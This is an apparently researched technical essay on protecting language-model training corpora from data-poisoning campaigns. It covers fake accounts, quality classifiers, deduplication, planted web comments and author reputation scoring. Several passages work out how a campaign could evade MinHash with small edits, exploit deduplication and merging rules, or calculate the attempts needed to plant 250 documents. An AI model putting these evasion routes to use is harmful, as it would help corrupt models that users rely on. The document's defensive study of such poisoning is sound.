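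A score based on past code would have rated Jia Tan highly until the day Freund published his finding. The complaints on the mailing list effectively vouched for Jia Tan, and a few accounts were enough. But xz is an extreme case, because a single success could have given the attacker access to a very large number of servers. A company selling supplements has less reason to wait two years, and a campaign can't easily place 250 documents through one trusted maintainer. There is no public evidence that anyone has spent that much effort on training data.

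Companies can avoid the wait by paying people who already have accounts. In its June 2026 report on r/biohackers, 404 Media describes firms that promote brands on Reddit with bots, sock puppets (extra accounts under false names) and accounts whose human owners are paid. One firm advertised "an army of agents" that publishes blog content and Reddit posts. The subreddit's moderators said they had tried many ways of using Reddit's own tools before limiting posts about peptides and hormone therapy to weekly threads. The community has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*.

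This version of events depends on the moderators' judgement, and moderators can't see who owns an account either. If they are right about the paid humans, a perfect Sybil test would still miss their accounts. Each one belongs to a different real person, may have passed every identity check and has an honest history apart from the paid posts, which are false.

### Finding accounts that belong together

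A group of fake accounts may give itself away by what its members have in common. Builders and researchers look for accounts that post the same links, reuse the same phrases or are active at the same moments. A common method compares accounts two at a time. It works like this for links:

1. List the links each account has posted, leaving out very popular ones that unrelated people often share.
2. For each pair of accounts, divide the number of links they have in common by the number of different links they posted between them. If each posted 20 links and 12 are the same, they posted 28 different links, and the result is 12 / 28, or about 0.43.
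3. Connect the pairs that score above a chosen cutoff, such as 0.30, and treat accounts connected to each other as a group.
4. Read a sample from each group before acting on it.

The same steps work for phrases, or for the five-minute periods in which both accounts posted.

Even a very accurate test can flag mostly innocent pairs at this scale. The 100,000 accounts on the invented platform form almost 5 billion pairs. If only one unrelated pair in a million scored above the cutoff by chance, the method would flag about 5,000 innocent pairs. A campaign of 50 accounts has only 1,225 pairs, so about four out of five flagged pairs would be innocent even if the method caught them all.

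Requiring a minimum group size reduces false matches, because chance rarely connects 50 accounts. StarScout, the program that found fake GitHub stars, had such a minimum and still missed about a quarter of the accounts in the campaign used to test it. A minimum doesn't protect honest groups with a real connection, such as students on the same course, who may all post the same links in the same week. It also lets campaigns below that size escape detection.

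These methods fail when accounts share little that a program can compare. A language model can write a fresh text for every account, which removes the repeated phrases, and a promotion can name a product without linking to it. Single-use accounts leave almost nothing to compare. Nimmo and colleagues had to link Secondary Infektion's items by hand, starting from a small set that Facebook had exposed in May 2019. They looked for the same combinations of websites, use of forged documents and language errors, such as a misplaced "the". This took several months for 2,500 items, and a corpus builder can't do it for a whole platform.

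Platform operators have more information, but Reddit's filters still missed 13 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts. With so few accounts, the 38% miss rate is only a rough estimate, and the filters may have caught the others for some reason other than the link between the accounts.

### Old names with new owners

An account's record can also pass to someone who didn't earn it. On GitHub, another person can register an abandoned username, and GitHub blocks reuse of only some popular repository addresses. Reddit doesn't release the names of deleted accounts, so the risk there comes mainly from sold accounts and stolen passwords. 404 Media reported in 2024 that companies were buying accounts to promote products on Reddit.

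Filing records under GitHub's permanent account identifiers solves the first problem, but it doesn't help when an account is sold, because the identifier stays the same. A builder can look for a long silence followed by a new subject, a different language or different posting hours. The same person might also return from parental leave with new interests, so this evidence is too weak to justify deleting anything. It may justify restarting the account's record from the break, which would make an old account worth little more to a buyer than a new one.

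### What corpus builders do with authors

Most rules about authors in openly documented corpora remove known bots. Reddit's AutoModerator, for example, posts the same notices under a great many threads. Facebook dropped comments by known bots from the Reddit data it used to train its 2020 chatbot BlenderBot. The developers of StarCoder, a code model from 2023, removed GitHub comments from accounts whose usernames contained words that suggested a bot. They also generally preferred discussions with at least two participants, which they took as a sign of quality.

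Rules that check usernames or count participants work on bots that don't hide. The Zurich accounts had ordinary usernames, and one party with two accounts can supply two participants. To protect privacy, StarCoder's developers then replaced usernames with numbers assigned separately within each conversation. Readers can tell which comments in a conversation share an author, but they can't use the numbers to follow that author into another conversation.

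No corpus documented in 2025 or 2026 appears to score individual authors. The source filters described for Olmo 3, CuraWeb, K2-V2 and FLUX work on web addresses, and their other filters work on text. This is partly because the usual extraction step removes account names, which would also be awkward to keep. Companies with licensed feeds could score authors, since those feeds probably include account names, but none has described doing so.

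An author record is a file on a person, even under a pseudonym. The Zurich team had a language model read a poster's last 100 posts and comments and guess the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Those guesses may often have been wrong, but anyone who collects complete posting histories can make them about millions of people who never agreed to it. European data-protection law generally treats pseudonymous records as personal data if the holder can link them to a person, and the holder then has duties to disclose and delete them.

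To score an account, a builder needs to keep only a page count, a total of grades, a count of removals and a code that stands for the account, rather than its full history. The code should depend on a secret key, because usernames are public and anyone could run a list of them through an ordinary hash function to find the matches. Deleting a record on request is less risky if new accounts have to earn trust, because a campaign that had its bad record erased would start again with no credit, just as it would under a new name.

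## Trust given to a document or to part of one

A builder who scores documents has a program grade the text of each page, then keeps or drops the page on that grade alone. This requires no account names or files on individual people. On the invented platform, the builder can drop a seeded page graded 0 despite the platform's mean of 0.70, without removing anyone else's work. But a seeded page graded 0.80 gets in even if the account that posted it is an hour old, so the protection depends on what the grade measures.

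### How builders train a quality classifier

Builders usually train the classifier on two collections, one of text they regard as good and one of ordinary web pages. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new page belongs with the good text, so its grade measures how closely the page resembles text that somebody chose.

*Olmo 3* used four sources of good text. ELI5 comes from a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The other three, OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, consist mostly of exchanges with AI chatbots. For contrast, *Olmo 3* sampled 30 GB of pages from a filtered version of Common Crawl. It graded pages with fastText, a simple model that represents words as lists of numbers, averages the lists over the page and calculates a probability from the average. This takes little enough compute to run on billions of pages, but the grade depends mainly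 on which words and phrases a page contains.

The team then applied the grades in three steps:

1. A second classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics.
2. Within each topic, the team ranked the pages by grade and divided them into 20 tiers.
3. It discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the better tiers more often, up to seven times for the best.

A page therefore competes only with others on its topic. If all 250 of a campaign's pages reached a tier that the builder repeated seven times, the model would train on 1,750 pages from the campaign, counting repeats. It is unclear whether those repeats would help an attack as much as 1,750 different pages.

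*Beam Model Technical Report* describes another way to get training examples. A large language model judged several hundred thousand pages using a handwritten prompt, and the developers trained a small classifier to reproduce its judgements. They tested the classifier on a small set of difficult pages picked by hand. It ranked a random good page above a random bad one 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two widely used public classifiers scored 65% and 52%. The first comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of filtering training text. The second, FineWeb-Edu, grades pages from 0 to 5 for academic subject matter and polish, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains.

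The test favours the developers' own classifier, because they chose the pages and wrote the judge's instructions. They also trained small models on pages that each classifier had ranked. A model trained with the DataComp-LM classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much computation to match one trained with theirs. The developers compared how well the models predicted other web text, so the result is evidence of efficient learning but little evidence of accuracy.

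The developers of these pipelines use "domain" to mean a kind of content rather than a web address, which can make it look as if the pipelines score sources. The five domains in *Beam Model Technical Report* are mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English text and non-English text. *Organize the Web* (2025), which introduced the topic labels that *Olmo 3* uses, applies the word to a page's topic and format. Of the 41 signals that Beam's developers first computed for each page, only the category on the UT1 blocklist describes where the page came from.

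### What the grade leaves out

The classifier in *Olmo 3* ignores who wrote a page. It may even help a campaign that writes with a language model, because the campaign's pages are likely to resemble the chatbot exchanges used as examples of good text. The team didn't measure this.

The grade doesn't measure truth either. Graf and colleagues simulated a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia and ran the page containing it through Olmo 3's filters. The page scored about 0.003, nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic, education and jobs. That minimum is only about 0.00001, so a page can pass while looking very little like the good text. A large language model acting as judge could probably catch the claim, but Beam's developers used their judge on only a tiny fraction of their pages, and a small classifier that imitates a judge's labels can't check facts.

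A page also gets the same grade whether it is the only one making a claim or one of a thousand. Builders handle repetition separately, through deduplication, which compares the wording of pages and not their claims.

### How builders remove copies

The simplest method calculates a fingerprint of each page's text and keeps one page per fingerprint. This reduced the pool for *Olmo 3* from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. It needs no information about accounts, so if the campaign on the invented platform posted the same text from 250 accounts, one copy would remain. But, as with the fingerprints in Common Crawl's index, changing one character produces a different fingerprint, so the altered copy would also be kept.

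To catch near-copies, builders break each page into overlapping sequences of a few words and calculate the Jaccard similarity of two pages, A and B:

J(A, B) = sequences found in both pages / sequences found in either page

Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion pages would take far too long, so builders use a shortcut called MinHash. A program runs each page's sequences through a series of scrambling functions and records the smallest result from each function. Two pages get the same smallest result from a given function with a probability equal to J. The share of matching results therefore approximates the similarity, as Penedo and colleagues explain. For *Olmo 3*, the program arranged the results in 26 bands of 11 and treated two pages as possible duplicates if they matched on a whole band. The chance of that is:

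P = 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶

Pairs of pages with a similarity of 0.80 had a 90% chance of becoming candidates, compared with about 40% at 0.70 and about 1% at 0.50. The team then checked which candidates reached 0.80 and kept one page from each group, which left 9.8 billion pages.

The common cutoff of 0.80 is strict enough that small edits can keep two near-copies from matching. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a Somali corpus, applies it to three-word sequences. A 40-word reply has 38 of these. Changing one word in the middle replaces three sequences, so the two versions share 35 out of 41, and J is 0.85. Changing a second word some distance away lowers J to 32 out of 44, or 0.73, and the builder keeps both versions. On a 400-word page, 15 well-spaced word changes bring J below 0.80.

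*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that MinHash does catch lightly paraphrased or reordered text. Both results can be right, because moving a paragraph changes only the few sequences at its edges, whereas small changes spread through the text break many sequences. A language model that rewrites a text from scratch leaves almost no sequences intact. Graf and colleagues point out that such models make it practical to produce planted text in bulk without duplicates.

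Slightly altered copies of a document may remain in a dataset if its builder searches for them in separate groups of pages. *Olmo 3* divided its pages into 32 groups and searched for near-copies only within each group. If it assigned pages to groups at random, about 32 of 250 near-copies would remain, roughly one per group.

The choice of which copy to keep also matters. From each set of near-copies, the same team kept the page with the latest crawl date. Suppose a campaign copies an honest 400-word page about a supplement, changes "unsafe" to "safe", and the crawler fetches the altered copy after the original. The rule would then keep the altered copy, unless the crawler fetched the original again later. This follows from the rule as described, and there is no report that anyone has exploited it. Penedo and colleagues kept a random copy, so the original has an even chance of being kept against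 one altered copy but only a one in eleven chance against ten. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes ranking the copies by source and quality, which can protect a trusted source's text from being replaced by an altered copy.

Some corpus builders give a page more weight if it has many copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one page from each group of near-copies and gives it a training weight that grows with the size of the group. It limits the weight for very large groups, which tend to be spam or standard notices. The weights are optional, but using them gives a campaign a reason to post near-copies from many accounts, because the copies add weight to the one that is kept.

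### Planted comments on other people's pages

These methods treat each page as a single piece of writing, but visitors can add text to many pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would end up in a training corpus. They call the method HalfLife, and it multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

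To estimate the first, the team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. To estimate the others, it replaced real comments in the stored pages with its own question-and-answer texts, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Olmo 3's extraction and filtering steps. It posted nothing on real websites.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
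| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| Page passes all three filtering stages | 5.5% |

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. Both figures are larger than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 corpus, 0.067% of documents. The comparison assumes that a comment is placed on every page that has comments, so it shows the size of the opportunity and doesn't predict the size of any campaign.

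The 3.4% is the least certain of these numbers. An appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, more than twice the total number of pages scanned in the main text, though they came from half as many crawl files. The two counts therefore can't describe the same sample. Only 84,429 of the appendix's pages, or 23%, had forms that accept comments without an account.

A comment's content seems to matter less than the page it appears on. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and the team did not consider the difference from 5.5% significant. The team also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but survival didn't improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, and a short comment barely changes that score.

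Deduplication does little to stop planted comments, even identical ones. Two different 500-word articles with the same 40-word comment share only about 4% of their three-word sequences, far below the 80% cutoff. Olmo 3 also removes repeated passages, but only those of at least 500 bytes, and 37.5 English words take up roughly 225 bytes. The duplicate-document filter in the team's simulation made no difference to survival.

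Some of what strangers can put on a page doesn't reach a corpus this way. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in the same crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

### Attempts needed for 250 pages

The campaign in the running example wants 250 pages in the corpus. If it relied on planted comments, it would need:

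250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider within reach of automated commenting. An attempt here means visiting a page, and most pages have no comments, so only about 6,500 of the 190,000 visits would end in a posted comment. If the campaign avoided sites that require an account, it would succeed about a quarter as often and need roughly 820,000 visits, but it would post about the same number of comments.

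These numbers may be too high because the estimate starts from pages the crawler has already fetched, which leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the campaign has posted. It also leaves out spam filters and moderators who delete comments. The numbers may be too low if the campaign doesn't choose pages at random. Open corpora usually record the address of each page, so the campaign could target pages that passed the filters last time. Graf and colleagues warn that open corpora are more exposed for this reason, but did not measure how much such targeting would help the campaign.

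The 0.13% doesn't apply to whole posts, such as a new blog entry or Reddit thread. The 3.4% drops out of the calculation because someone who writes the page doesn't have to find one that accepts comments. A post probably survives extraction more often than a comment does, because extraction programs try to keep a page's main text. The 5.5% reflects the quality of pages that happened to have comments, but a campaign can write its own page to suit the filters. The chance that a crawler finds a new page matters more, and on Reddit it is close to zero for a crawler that obeys robots.txt.

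If the invented platform's crawler fetches one in ten of the campaign's posts and half of those pass, the campaign would need 250 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 5,000 posts. Both rates are invented, and with real ones the number could be anywhere from a few hundred to more than any campaign could write.

### How planted opinions changed small models

Graf and colleagues also tested how such text affects a model trained on it. They wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts favouring Citroen over Renault, 60 favouring Boeing over Airbus and 60 favouring Pfizer over Moderna. They used 40 of each set as planted text and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Olmo 3's web text, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Then they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the text favouring the planted choice than to the same text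 with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about 50% of the time.

The team tested each model before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a raw model to answer requests. The tuning data contained no planted text. These are the results for the largest model:

| Planted share of tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
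| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the lowest dose clearly changed the raw model, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining two or three points are too small to interpret with confidence because each pair of rivals has only 20 test items. The planted text in these tests was laid out like a chat with an assistant, a format that is easy to filter. The team also tried a version without labels, closer to an ordinary comment. At the highest dose, it raised the raw model's score by 18.2 points, but no effect remained after tuning.

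Tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, today's much larger assistants would show little of the effect, but these experiments stop at 1.3 billion parameters and use one tuning recipe.

Even the lowest dose was much larger than 250 documents. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per text, that is about 10,000 copies drawn from 40 originals. Placing 10,000 comments at an inclusion rate of 0.13% would take nearly 8 million visits. The experiment doesn't show how few texts would be enough, because the team didn't test a smaller share.

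Some builders now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, and how well this removes planted text also depends on the kind of text. The team had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred pages with planted text. The gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of them, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects well against hidden triggers but poorly against propaganda.

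### Scoring comments separately

A page with comments has the same weakness as a community or a platform, on a smaller scale. Suppose a 400-word thread on the invented platform has a grade of 0.70, and treat the grade as an average over its words. Strangers could add 66 words that the classifier considers worthless, and the grade would still be 0.60:

(400 × 0.70 + 66 × 0) / 466 ≈ 0.60

The thread passes the cutoff, so the planted words are accepted with it. One more worthless word would put the thread below the cutoff and remove everyone's replies.

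Builders can avoid this by separating comments from the rest of the page, which Graf and colleagues call comment-aware extraction. Like matching replies to accounts, this has to happen before text extraction, which usually discards the code that marks where comments begin and end. Many sites use the same software, which makes the work easier. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments in the team's appendix, so one rule for its standard layout would cover most of them.

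Once the comments are separate, the builder can drop them all or filter them more strictly. Dropping them does little harm on a news page, where readers come mainly for the article, but on a question-and-answer page it removes the most useful text. The thread about yellow leaves would keep the question and lose every answer, including the one from fern_and_fig.

Grading each comment separately saves the good answers, but the usual filters don't suit short texts. Length rules removed 40% of the original pool for *Olmo 3*, more than any other rule, and many comments would fail them. A short comment also gives a classifier little text to judge. "Probably too much water, so check the roots" is a good answer about yellow leaves but meaningless without the question. A builder can grade the comment together with the question, though a model that can judge whether an answer fits its question needs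 more compute than fastText. A fluent false comment will still pass, as a fluent false page does. If the builder keeps the author's name next to the comment, the grade can also reflect the account's record.

Part of the *Olmo 3* corpus also uses fragments, though for a different purpose. The team selected Reddit communities on academic subjects, paired posts with comments on them, and had GPT-4o-mini turn each pair into multiple-choice questions. These questions supplied 5.9 billion tokens, about 6% of the text for a later training stage. Selecting communities means trusting sections of the site, so a campaign would have to post in one of them to plant an answer. If the planted answer got through, it could reach the model as the correct answer to a question, with no sign that it came from a Reddit comment.

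### Comparing snapshots of a page

A builder with several copies of a page from different dates can also see which text is new. Graf and colleagues propose this as a defence but did not test it. It could work like this:

1. Before removing duplicates, collect every stored copy of the page's address and sort the copies by date.
2. Separate the comments from the main text in each copy.
3. Mark any comment that appears only in the latest copy as new.
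4. Leave new comments out until a later crawl shows that they are still there.

The delay between copies gives moderators time to delete spam, and the builder doesn't need access to the platform's removal records. Comparing the copies would also catch the Wikipedia attack that Carlini and colleagues described, because a sentence added just before one copy would normally be gone by the next.

Common practice works against this defence. When near-copies of a page come from different crawls, the deduplication rule for *Olmo 3* keeps the latest, which has the newest and least-reviewed comments. A dataset builder could instead keep the main text from the latest copy and only the comments that also appear in an earlier one.

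Many pages appear in only one crawl, so the builder has nothing to compare them with. A new thread is entirely new text, so the method would either leave it out for a month or more or let it through unchecked. Surviving until the next crawl is also weak evidence on a site that nobody maintains. On an abandoned blog with an open comment form, a planted comment can stay up for years.

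## Estimating reputation when an account has few pages

Grading only the text of a page or comment can't catch a fluent falsehood, so a builder also needs evidence about the author, and most authors leave little. The Substack newsletters in Common Crawl average about six pages each, and many Reddit accounts post once or twice. A single page graded 0.95 may be a careful writer's work or a campaign's first post.

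In *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2014) scored Wikipedia users by the accuracy of the city populations they had entered. Most of the 4,107 users had made only a few of the 50,561 claims. A user with one claim can only score 0% or 100%, so the score is close to random. Excluding everyone with less than 1% as many claims as the busiest user removed 20.74% of all claims, and the population estimates became less accurate as the team excluded more users.

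### What Knowledge-Based Trust measures

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) scored web sources of different sizes by the share of their factual claims that were correct. Sixteen programs processed more than two billion pages and extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Having few facts did not lower a source's score if those facts were correct.

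Nobody could check that many facts by hand, so the team estimated the facts and the sources together:

1. It gave every source a starting accuracy of 0.8.
2. It estimated whether each page really made the claim or an extraction program had misread it. Misreadings were far more common than false claims.
3. It estimated which value was true, giving more weight to accurate sources.
4. It reset each source's accuracy to the average probability that its claims were true, then returned to step 2.

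The third step works like a vote. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15. USA then has a probability of 0.995. Three more pages for Kenya would give Kenya a probability of about 0.94. The calculation treats the pages as independent, an assumption that a campaign with many accounts deliberately violates. Dong and colleagues note that detecting copying among billions of sources remains an open problem.

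### How SplitAndMerge chooses the unit

Dong and colleagues preferred to judge sources in the smallest possible units, because pages on the same site can differ in accuracy. But 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts, and more than a billion pages yielded only one. At the other extreme, 15 websites each supplied over 100 million facts, which slowed the computation.

Their SplitAndMerge algorithm adjusts the units to the evidence. It arranges sources in three levels. The largest is a website, the next is one kind of fact on that website (such as dates of birth), and the smallest is that kind of fact on a single page. The user sets a minimum and a maximum size, and the algorithm starts with the smallest units:

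1. If a unit has too few facts, merge it into the next larger one and check the size again. A website that is still too small stays as it is.
2. If a unit has too many facts, deal them out at random into groups of similar size.
3. Keep every unit whose size is acceptable.

The paper's example starts with 1,000 sources on one website, each holding a single fact of a different kind from a different page. A source should have at least 5 facts and at most 500. In the first pass, the algorithm drops the distinction between pages, but each source still has only one fact because the kinds differ. In the second, it drops the distinction between kinds of fact, which merges everything into one source for the whole website. That source has 1,000 facts, so the third pass splits it at random into two sources of 500.

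The team tested the algorithm with limits of 5 and 10,000, using facts they could label true or false, mostly with Freebase, a public database. Squared error in this table is the average squared gap between a fact's estimated probability and its label. Ranking quality is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when true facts rank above false ones. Coverage is the share of facts that received a probability.

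| Starting accuracies | Units | Squared error | Ranking quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every source | Smallest | 0.105 | 0.439 | 0.849 |
| 0.8 for every source | Split and merged | 0.090 | 0.449 | 0.939 |
| From labelled facts | Smallest | 0.054 | 0.693 | 0.864 |
| From labelled facts | Split and merged | 0.059 | 0.631 | 0.955 |

Without labels, merging reduced the error and let the team score more facts. A page with one fact gives almost no evidence of its own reliability, so the average of its neighbours is a better guide.

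When labels set the starting values, the smallest units gave better predictions than merged ones, although merging still covered more facts. Dong and colleagues explain that good starting values help most where a source has little data. A tiny source then begins with information specific to it, which merging blends into a group average. These labels came from the same collection as the test labels, so the benefit might be smaller on new facts.

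The same reasoning applies to accounts. If a moderator has confirmed that an account with two pages is advertising, the builder should keep that finding attached to the account. Merging makes sense for the many small accounts that nobody has examined.

### Why random splitting doesn't stop seeding

Dong and colleagues split large sources to save computing time, and they split them at random to change the estimates as little as possible. Each round of the calculation ran about three times faster, and the total time fell by half.

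That is the wrong property for a defence against seeding. With a maximum of 10,000 pages per group, the algorithm would divide the invented platform's 2,000,000 pages into 200 groups. Each would contain one or two of the campaign's 250 pages, and the groups would all still average about 0.70 because they would have the same mixture of authors.

A defence has to split by who can publish, so that the campaign's pages can't land among an honest author's.

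The campaign could also exploit the merging step. If a builder adapts it to accounts and keeps the minimum of five pages, an account with fewer pages receives a group score instead of one based on its own record. The campaign could then spread its 250 pages over 63 accounts, with at most four pages each.

### Shrinkage

A smoother rule lets an account's own record count for more as it grows. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015), an earlier paper from the Google project, had suggested something similar. Its authors found that dropping small sources improved predictions but left some facts without any estimate, and proposed borrowing evidence from related sources instead. The usual method is shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards a common value:

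score = (n × own mean + k × prior) / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of pages the account has, and the own mean is their average grade. The prior is the score the builder assumes before seeing any pages, and *k* is the number of pages the prior counts for. If the prior is the score of the larger unit the account belongs to, the formula is a gradual form of back-off.

Take *k* = 10 and use the platform's mean of 0.70 as the prior. An account with no pages has a score of 0.70, already above the cutoff of 0.60. An account with two perfect pages has:

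(2 × 1.00 + 10 × 0.70) / 12 = 0.75

If the builder gives newcomers a prior of 0.30, the account with two perfect pages scores (2 + 3) / 12 = 0.42 and fails. An account with fifty pages averaging 0.90 scores (45 + 3) / 60 = 0.80 and passes, because its own pages carry five times the weight of the prior.

Li and colleagues called the choice of *k* an open question. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of shrinkage in economics, give a formula for the weight on a unit's own data that implies an answer when only chance is at work:

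k = variance of page grades within an account / variance of true averages between accounts

If pages vary around their account's average with a variance of 0.09, and the accounts' true averages vary with a variance of 0.009, *k* is 10. If the variance between accounts were four times as large, *k* would be 2.5, because a few pages would be stronger evidence about an account. The builder can estimate the variance between accounts by subtracting the part due to chance from the variance of their observed averages.

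Hull and Kolesár applied the method to estimates of how much schools in one North Carolina district raised test scores. For elementary schools, shrinkage cut the average squared error by an estimated 24%, but it makes estimates worse for units that really are extreme. By their condition, an account's estimate gets worse if its true average lies more than √(2 + k/n) standard deviations from the prior. With two pages, *k* = 10 and the variances above, that distance is about 0.25, so shrinking toward a prior of 0.70 worsens the estimate for any account whose true average is below 0.45.

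Accounts opened for seeding are likely to be among those extremes. Hull and Kolesár also warn that people may manipulate the estimates, as schools have done by cheating on tests or changing which students take them. Shrinkage corrects for bad luck in a small sample, but not for manipulated grades.

### The starting score for newcomers

With the platform's mean as the prior, an account with a single page graded 0 gets 7 / 11, or 0.64, and passes. The campaign can therefore place all its pages by posting once from each of 250 accounts. If the classifier grades its pages 0.50, each account can post ten before its score drops below the cutoff, so 25 accounts are enough.

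A lower prior blocks this route but also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. The next table uses *k* = 10 and a cutoff of 0.60. The last column assumes that the campaign has 250 accounts, each with one seeded page graded 0, and adds ordinary pages graded 0.90 until every account passes.

| Prior for newcomers | Pages needed if they average 0.90 | Pages needed if they average 0.70 | Pages needed if they average 0.65 | Ordinary pages the campaign must add |
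|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 3,000 |

A prior of 0.30 is very strict. The platform's average account, with 20 pages and a mean grade of 0.70, would fail. An honest writer whose pages average 0.65 would need 60 of them to pass. Writers in small languages would probably do worse than the average account, because they may have fewer readers to write for and a classifier trained mostly on English text may underrate them.

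The campaign can also reduce the number of ordinary pages it needs by using fewer accounts. Each account needs ten ordinary pages to overcome a prior of 0.30, plus two for every seeded page. Ten accounts would need 600 ordinary pages in total instead of 3,000. That is only 100 more than under a plain average, but the campaign would lose much more each time a moderator caught an account. If the classifier scores the seeded pages at 0.90, the campaign needs no ordinary pages, and 25 accounts with ten seeded pages each would pass.

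Designers of file-sharing networks, where users who take files without sharing any can return under new names, have faced the same choice. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes giving newcomers the highest starting reputation at which users still gain nothing by returning under a new name. A prior of 0.55 comes close to this on the invented platform. It excludes every account with only one page, even if that page is perfect, but admits an average writer after five pages.

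*Resource allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2015) suggests lowering the starting reputation when many users are changing names and raising it when few are. A corpus builder could do this from one crawl to the next, but only if they can measure abuse, because a campaign that nobody notices wouldn't lower the starting reputation.

### Which accounts to borrow from

A builder can set the prior to the average reputation of a group of similar accounts instead of picking it by hand, so the main decision becomes which group to use.

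The platform-wide average is often the wrong value to shrink an account's estimate towards. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) examines estimates of how likely poor children in each American neighbourhood were to prosper as adults. Neighbourhoods with few poor children had noisier estimates but tended to offer better prospects, so shrinking their estimates towards the national average made them too low. For a few measures, choosing neighbourhoods by these shrunken estimates gave worse results than using the raw ones. Chen instead shrinks each estimate towards the average for neighbourhoods with similarly noisy estimates. In simulations, this achieved over 90% of the possible improvement, compared with 70% on average for the usual method.

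For a corpus builder, this means comparing small accounts with other small accounts. Their average grade could be below the platform's because many are throwaways, or above it because people sometimes register to share something they know well. The builder can calculate this average from the grades it already has, but its accuracy depends on the classifier.

Grouping accounts by community is risky because a campaign can choose which community it posts in. If the houseplant community averages 0.85 and the builder uses that as the prior for accounts that post there, a newcomer's first page passes with a score of 0.77 even if its grade is 0. A safer group is one the newcomer can't easily pick, such as the accounts that signed up in the same week.

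Suppose 500 people join the invented platform in an ordinary week and post one page each, with a mean grade of 0.70. If the campaign opens all 250 accounts in that week and posts pages graded 0, the group's mean falls to 350 / 750, or 0.47. The seeded pages then score 0.42 and fail. An honest newcomer with a page graded 0.90 scores 0.51 and also fails, because they joined in the same week as the campaign. The campaign can avoid this by opening no more than 30 accounts a week, which would take nine weeks.

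Grouping accounts by sign-up date lengthens a seeding campaign from an afternoon to two months. The grouping requires each account's creation date, which a licensed feed may supply but a crawled page usually doesn't. If the seeded pages get good grades, the group's mean grade won't fall, but a sudden rise in sign-ups may still be visible.

Grouping accounts by language is also useful. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes how statisticians first shrank county figures towards a state average and later towards a prediction based on each county's own records. A builder could likewise compare a Slovak writer with other Slovak writers instead of the whole platform. This would reduce the penalty on small languages, but a campaign can distort a small group more easily than a large one.

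A platform could also base a newcomer's score on the reputations of the people who vouch for them. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) describes such a system, RepuLink, and tests it on data from Epinions, a review site whose members could declare trust in one another. New members with 50 endorsers started with high scores when most of the endorsers had good reputations and low scores when most had bad ones. This shows that the calculation works as intended, but it is harder to tell whether it resists bought endorsements. Few platforms record endorsements of this kind.

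### Lower confidence bounds

Instead of assuming a prior, a builder can judge each account by a cautious estimate of its quality. A lower confidence bound is a value that the true average probably exceeds. If page grades have a standard deviation of 0.30, a common version is:

lower bound = own mean − 1.96 × 0.30 / √n

An account with two pages averaging 0.90 gets 0.48 and fails, while one with four such pages gets 0.61 and passes. An account averaging 0.70 needs 35 pages to pass, and one averaging 0.65 needs 139. Excellent writers can therefore pass with few pages, but ordinary writers need even more pages than they would with a prior of 0.30. The builder chooses a confidence level instead of a prior, and that choice has the same effect.

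Li and colleagues used a related method, weighting each source by the highest plausible estimate of its errors. In their example, two sources have made equally small errors so far, one over 200 claims and the other over two. A plain estimate gives both a weight of 0.48, while the cautious one gives 0.94 to the source with 200 claims and 0.03 to the source with two. On the city populations, the method had an average error of 1,203 people, compared with 1,425 for the best of the other methods.

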